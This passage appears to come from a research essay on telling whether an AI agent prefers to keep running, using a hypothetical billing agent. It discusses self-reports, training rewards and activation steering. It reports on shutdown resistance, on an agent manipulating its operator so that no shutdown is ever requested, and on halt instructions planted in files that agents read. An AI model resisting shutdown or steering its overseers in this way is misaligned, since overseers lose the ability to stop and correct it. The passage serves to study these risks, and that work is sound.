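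The distinction comes from his example of a dog that drops what it finds when told to. The dog unconditionally prefers eating the thing to leaving it, and would eat it if nobody spoke. Conditional on being told to drop it, the dog prefers not to eat it. These preferences don't conflict, because eating the thing after being told to drop it is a different outcome from eating it when nobody has given an order.

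Thorstad applies this to Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what would follow from staying on. He argues that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop, so it doesn't settle what the agent would do once asked. To show this, he adds an earlier stage to Thornley's model, at which a person may or may not request a shutdown.

Stopping on request also does not show that an agent has no preference for staying on. An overseer who has only watched an agent respond to requests has learned its conditional preference, which can be the opposite of its unconditional one, as with the dog. Suppose an agent has no work left, expects 1,000 more steps and values each at 0.05 units, so staying on is worth 50 units to it. If it would lose 80 units by disobeying a request, it stops every time someone asks. When nobody asks, it would give up anything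 less than 50 units to stay on. A gap agent that values obeying at only 1 unit would also stop on every request, but it would give up nothing for more time.

An agent may also stop because it follows any instruction it reads. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents should have ignored it there, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests and Grok 4.6 stopped for 15. Both had resisted very few genuine requests. This may be partly because they readily follow any instruction to stop, which is not evidence of how they value running.

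The unconditional preference matters even if the agent always stops on command, partly because its aversion to disobeying may have a limit. The agent in the example would start to resist if it expected more than 1,600 further steps. An agent averse only to disobeying also has a reason to prevent the order from being given. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. An agent that cared about what people want, and not just what they say, would have less reason to do this, but a record of compliance doesn't show which kind of agent produced it.

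Compliance isn't evidence against a gap either, because an agent with a gap would also stop every time if it valued obedience. If the billing agent had stopped as soon as its operator told it to, the colleague would have learned that it obeys, but would have been no closer to knowing why it had earlier asked for three more hours when nobody had told it to stop.

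## Weighing self-reports, training history and internal measurements

Suppose that after the final report, the colleague asks the billing agent whether it wanted to keep running, and the agent says yes, because it likes to finish a job. This seems to be a new kind of evidence, since the agent might know something about itself that its choices don't reveal. An overseer may also know how developers trained the agent, or have access to its internal activity.

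### An agent that reads its own log

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by working out what attitude would explain their behavior. His self-perception theory applies mainly when someone has no firm attitude to begin with. In one experiment, Bem played people a recording of a man praising a tedious peg-turning task. He told some listeners that the man had earned $1 and others $20. The $1 group thought the man had enjoyed the task more. An earlier experiment had found a similar difference among people who did the task themselves and then praised it for pay. Bem's listeners could only go by the man's conduct and pay, so the people in the earlier experiment could have judged their own attitudes the same way.

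The rival explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their attitudes. They may relieve it by changing those attitudes. Greenwald (1975) argued that experiments could not decide between the two theories. Later work suggested that each explains some cases, and that self-perception fits better when the original attitude is weak. In 1981, for example, Chaiken and Baldwin gave people questionnaires that reminded them either of their environmentally friendly habits or of their lapses. People with weak views on the environment then described themselves to match whichever they had just recalled, while people with firm views hardly changed.

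*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that people can explain their own behaviour with the same theory they use to explain other people's. A language-model agent can easily do this too, because the text it works from usually includes its own log. The billing agent could repeat the colleague's four-step inference, including the false third premise, and reply that it wants to keep running.

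Suppose that with its log in view, the agent would say yes 90% of the time whether it had a preference gap or preferred to continue. A yes would then leave the colleague's odds at four to one. If the agent had a little insight into itself, and said yes 95% of the time with the preference and 80% without it, a yes would raise the odds only to 4.75 to one.

### Confident reasons for a choice

People can also be wrong about why they chose something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

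In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices as an observer would, by working out what would plausibly have caused them. They cite Latané and Darley's finding that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. The participants insisted that the others had not influenced them, and people who had only heard the experiments described made the same mistake.

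The evidence is limited partly because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than their subjects' reports. They also accept that reports will often be right when the real cause is obvious. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who take the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are mistaken about what people introspect on. A shopper can be right that one pair seems best and wrong about why. Similarly, the stocking study casts less doubt on the report "I want to keep running" than on "I asked for more time because I wanted to keep running".

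But people can also be wrong about which option they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as the real ones, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of the real preference could survive.

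In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar experiment in which people chose between AI-written replies and missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also told fifteen language models that they had preferred a reply they had in fact rejected. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, but they could reread their earlier reasoning. When Wu left only the choice visible, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Social pressure was more effective. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pushed them to change, thirteen gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. If the colleague's question made the expected answer obvious, the agent might have said yes for that reason alone.

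Written reasoning has a similar weakness. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used them but acknowledged doing so in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The reasons given in the ShutdownMod replies may therefore be incomplete too.

An overseer can check whether the agent is relying on its log. They can restore the agent to its state at the end of the job, edit the log to remove any request for more time, and repeat the question. They can also ask the question without giving the agent a log. If the answer changes with the log, it adds little to what the log contained.

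### How a false report can become true

An agent may act on what it has said about itself. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given a photograph they had not chosen went on to prefer it in later choices. In other experiments Wu cites, reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted their voting intentions.

Language models can do something similar. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers used random sampling to pick one of several options for a model, then wrote the pick into its history. The model's later preference matched the pick in about 99% of cases, and its explanations also followed the pick. A gap agent that had taken a nine-hour run by chance might likewise explain afterwards why nine hours was better.

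Whether the earlier answer is presented as the model's own seems to matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer that is visible and presented as its own. When researchers attributed the answer to another model, the tested model switched answers about equally often whether the earlier answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%).

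Suppose the billing agent has a gap and splits its choices evenly between six and nine hours. It then tells the colleague that it wants to keep running, the statement stays in its context, and it picks nine hours every time from then on. On Thornley's definition, it now prefers the longer run, at least while the statement is in its context. Deleting the statement and repeating the offer would show whether the preference depends on it. If developers trained the agent further on that conversation, the preference might persist after the conversation ends.

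The overseer should ask about the preference in one session and test it in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when models answered a detailed questionnaire and were tested in the same session, their self-reports matched their behaviour about as well as people's intentions match what they do. When the test came in a separate session, the match disappeared for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but held up on two other tasks.

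### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

A self-report adds independent evidence only if it is more accurate than an observer's inference from the same information. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly doesn't count a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness if someone could infer it from what the model has already written.

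One way to test this is to train a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, train a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, and compare their predictions. In one such experiment, the model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did. This might show only that the second model was a poor stand-in. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore tests whether a model predicts itself better than another model with nearly identical knowledge does. It found no such advantage on questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), similarity between models largely explained the apparent self-knowledge. Researchers don't agree on how good the second model has to be. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions limits on how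 much computation it may use and on what it may know, such as the order of the training data.

The most encouraging result for self-reports comes from models that researchers had trained to have specific preferences. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices, then asked them what weights they used. The correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50, respectively, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models could not have achieved this by guessing what most people prefer, and further training on accurate reports improved their accuracy. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

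*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) reports much worse results for behaviour that matters more for safety, such as misusing a tool or lying under pressure. Across nine evaluations, models' predictions of their own conduct correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Models also described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general, so a model's denial of any wish to keep running is less informative.

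*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though this ability doesn't transfer easily between models or tasks. The studies used different tasks, so both could be right. A model may be able to predict its next answer to a puzzle but not its behavior during a shutdown.

Researchers have also added concepts to a model's internal activity to test whether the model notices. Wu cites a success rate of only 20% for the best models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something unusual had happened but not what it was, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If a preference about how long to run behaved like an added concept, an agent might notice that something was influencing it but misidentify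 what it was.

### What a report about run length would have to pass

"Do you want to keep running?" is a poor question because it invites a yes or no from an agent that may have no preference. It is better for the overseer to ask the agent to predict how often it would choose the nine-hour run over the six-hour run in a hundred fresh starts, then ask again with 100 more checked accounts added to the six-hour run. A gap agent that knew itself well, and normally split its choices evenly, would say about fifty both times. An output maximiser would say a hundred for the original offer and, if the added accounts put the six-hour run ahead in output, zero for the new one.

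The overseer could also test how far to trust such answers by training copies of the agent to have known preferences. Some copies would value an extra hour of running at anything from minus 50 to plus 50 checked accounts, and others would have a gap. The training examples should show choices without describing the preference behind them. In a new session and without its log, each copy would then predict how much it would give up for more time in the costly-shift test. These predictions should track what the copies do give up. They should also be more accurate than predictions from a copy of the untrained model that has seen the same records, and more accurate than each copy's answer about AI agents in general.

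Even if the copies passed, the original agent's preference may have formed differently and be harder for it to report. But if the copies failed, the overseer would have good reason to disregard what the original agent says about run length.

### What the training rewards favour

Training history is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself. The table shows what some kinds of reward would favour if the agent learned to maximise them.

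| Reward in training | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Output added up over a run that the agent can prolong | Longer runs, if the extra time is productive |
| A bonus for every step of a run that the agent can prolong | Longer runs, even idle ones |
| A penalty for every step until the agent ends its run | Shorter runs |
| Output over runs of fixed length | No particular length |
| DReST, which pays less for repeating a length | A random choice of length, whatever each run yields |

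Suppose developers had trained the billing agent on jobs like the one in the log and rewarded it for each checked account. With the probabilities used earlier, asking for more time would have earned more reward on average than staying silent, so training would have strongly reinforced asking.

Some rewards depend on length without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices between replies to score new ones. Wu trained reward models on such choices, swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a growing share of them. The correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with none swapped to 0.39 with half swapped, when the choices carried no information about which reply people preferred. An agent that writes more before it declares a job finished will also run for longer, though writing a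 longer reply is not the same as delaying shutdown.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown in questionnaires after more training on human feedback. Because this finding relies on self-reports, it is evidence that training changed what the models say, but it does not show what they would choose.

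We can't tell what an agent learned just from knowing what it was rewarded for. If, during training, an agent often asked for more time, it may have come to prefer longer runs or more output. It may also have learned to tell the operator about unfinished work, or formed a habit of asking whenever a deadline is near. All of these would have earned about the same reward, and they would lead to different behavior only in situations that training didn't include.

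Training history does affect how much other evidence an overseer needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in fifty agents trained on output in extendable runs ends up with a gap, compared with nine in ten of those trained with DReST. Before any test, the odds are 49 to 1 against a gap for an agent from the first group and 9 to 1 in favour for an agent from the second. Now suppose each agent refuses all four offers in the costly-shift test. An agent with a gap that refuses each offer 88% of the time would refuse all four about 60% of the time. If an agent without a gap would refuse all four 1% of the time, this result multiplies the odds of a gap by 60. The first agent is then only slightly more likely than not to have a gap, while the odds for the second are 540 to 1 in favour.

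### Looking for run length inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small program trained to read some quantity from the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). They can also steer the model by changing those activations while it runs, then see how its behaviour changes.

A probe that could read the agent's expected run length wouldn't distinguish between the hypotheses, because a gap agent may also represent how long it is likely to run. Researchers would need to show that this expectation affects the agent's choices when the value of the work stays the same.

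Suppose an agent chooses between two options, Free and Paid. Free yields 1 unit in the first step and Paid yields 0.9, and the agent expects a 50% chance of a second step with either. Researchers then steer the agent to expect an 80% chance of a second step with Paid, and change nothing else. The table shows what three agents would choose, depending on what the second step yields.

| Agent | Before steering | After, if the second step yields 2 units | After, if it yields nothing |
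|---|---|---|---|
| Gap agent | Free | Free | Free |
| Output maximiser | Free | Paid | Free |
| Step counter with b at 0.5 | Free | Paid | Paid |

This is a costly-shift test in which the researchers change the agent's belief directly, so they don't have to persuade it that the offer is real. If expecting to run longer caused the agent's choice even in the last column, that would be some of the best evidence available that it prefers to keep running, at least for anyone who thinks preferences are mental states.

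Steering may change more than one belief. The same adjustment might make the work seem more valuable, or just make one answer more likely. Researchers should check that it doesn't change choices between options of the same expected length, and that random adjustments of the same size don't have the same effect.

Davaripour's experiment shows how far current work can be from this. It gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model, multiple-choice questions in which KEEP left a process running and STOP accepted its shutdown. When a detector identified a shutdown question and the model preferred KEEP, the software tried up to five strengths of steering towards STOP. On new questions, the detector found 75% of the shutdown scenarios. The experiment presented each scenario with its answers in both orders. The model preferred KEEP in 84 of the resulting tests, and steering changed its choice in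 2 of them. In both cases, the model had chosen STOP without steering when the answers came in the other order, so its preference for KEEP depended partly on the layout.

Even a large effect wouldn't have shown a preference about run length. Davaripour derived the steering direction from the difference between the model's scores for KEEP and STOP, so it was built to change the answer, whatever the reason behind that answer. Davaripour also warns that a KEEP answer doesn't demonstrate a motive or intention to preserve itself. In the new shutdown scenarios that the detector found, the model chose KEEP in 33 of 68 tests when it faced shutdown itself, and in 51 of 76 when another process did. A wish to keep itself running wouldn't explain why the model protected other processes more often.

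Steering can work much better than this for other behaviour. Davaripour cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, who found an internal direction that controls refusal of harmful requests in each of the 13 chat models they tested. Also in 2024, Rimsky and colleagues tested steering on questions about survival instinct in Llama 2, a larger model. But a direction that changes answers about survival may only change how the model talks about itself. To study run length, researchers would have to find the direction with one set of tasks, then test it on another set in which the agent must give something up when it chooses.

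If steering the expected length left an agent's choices unchanged, the agent might have a gap, or the researchers might have steered the wrong thing. They could check the method on the copies trained to have known preferences. It should change the choices of copies that value extra hours but not those of copies with a gap. Until the method passes this test, failing to find a length preference in the original agent is weak evidence that it has none.
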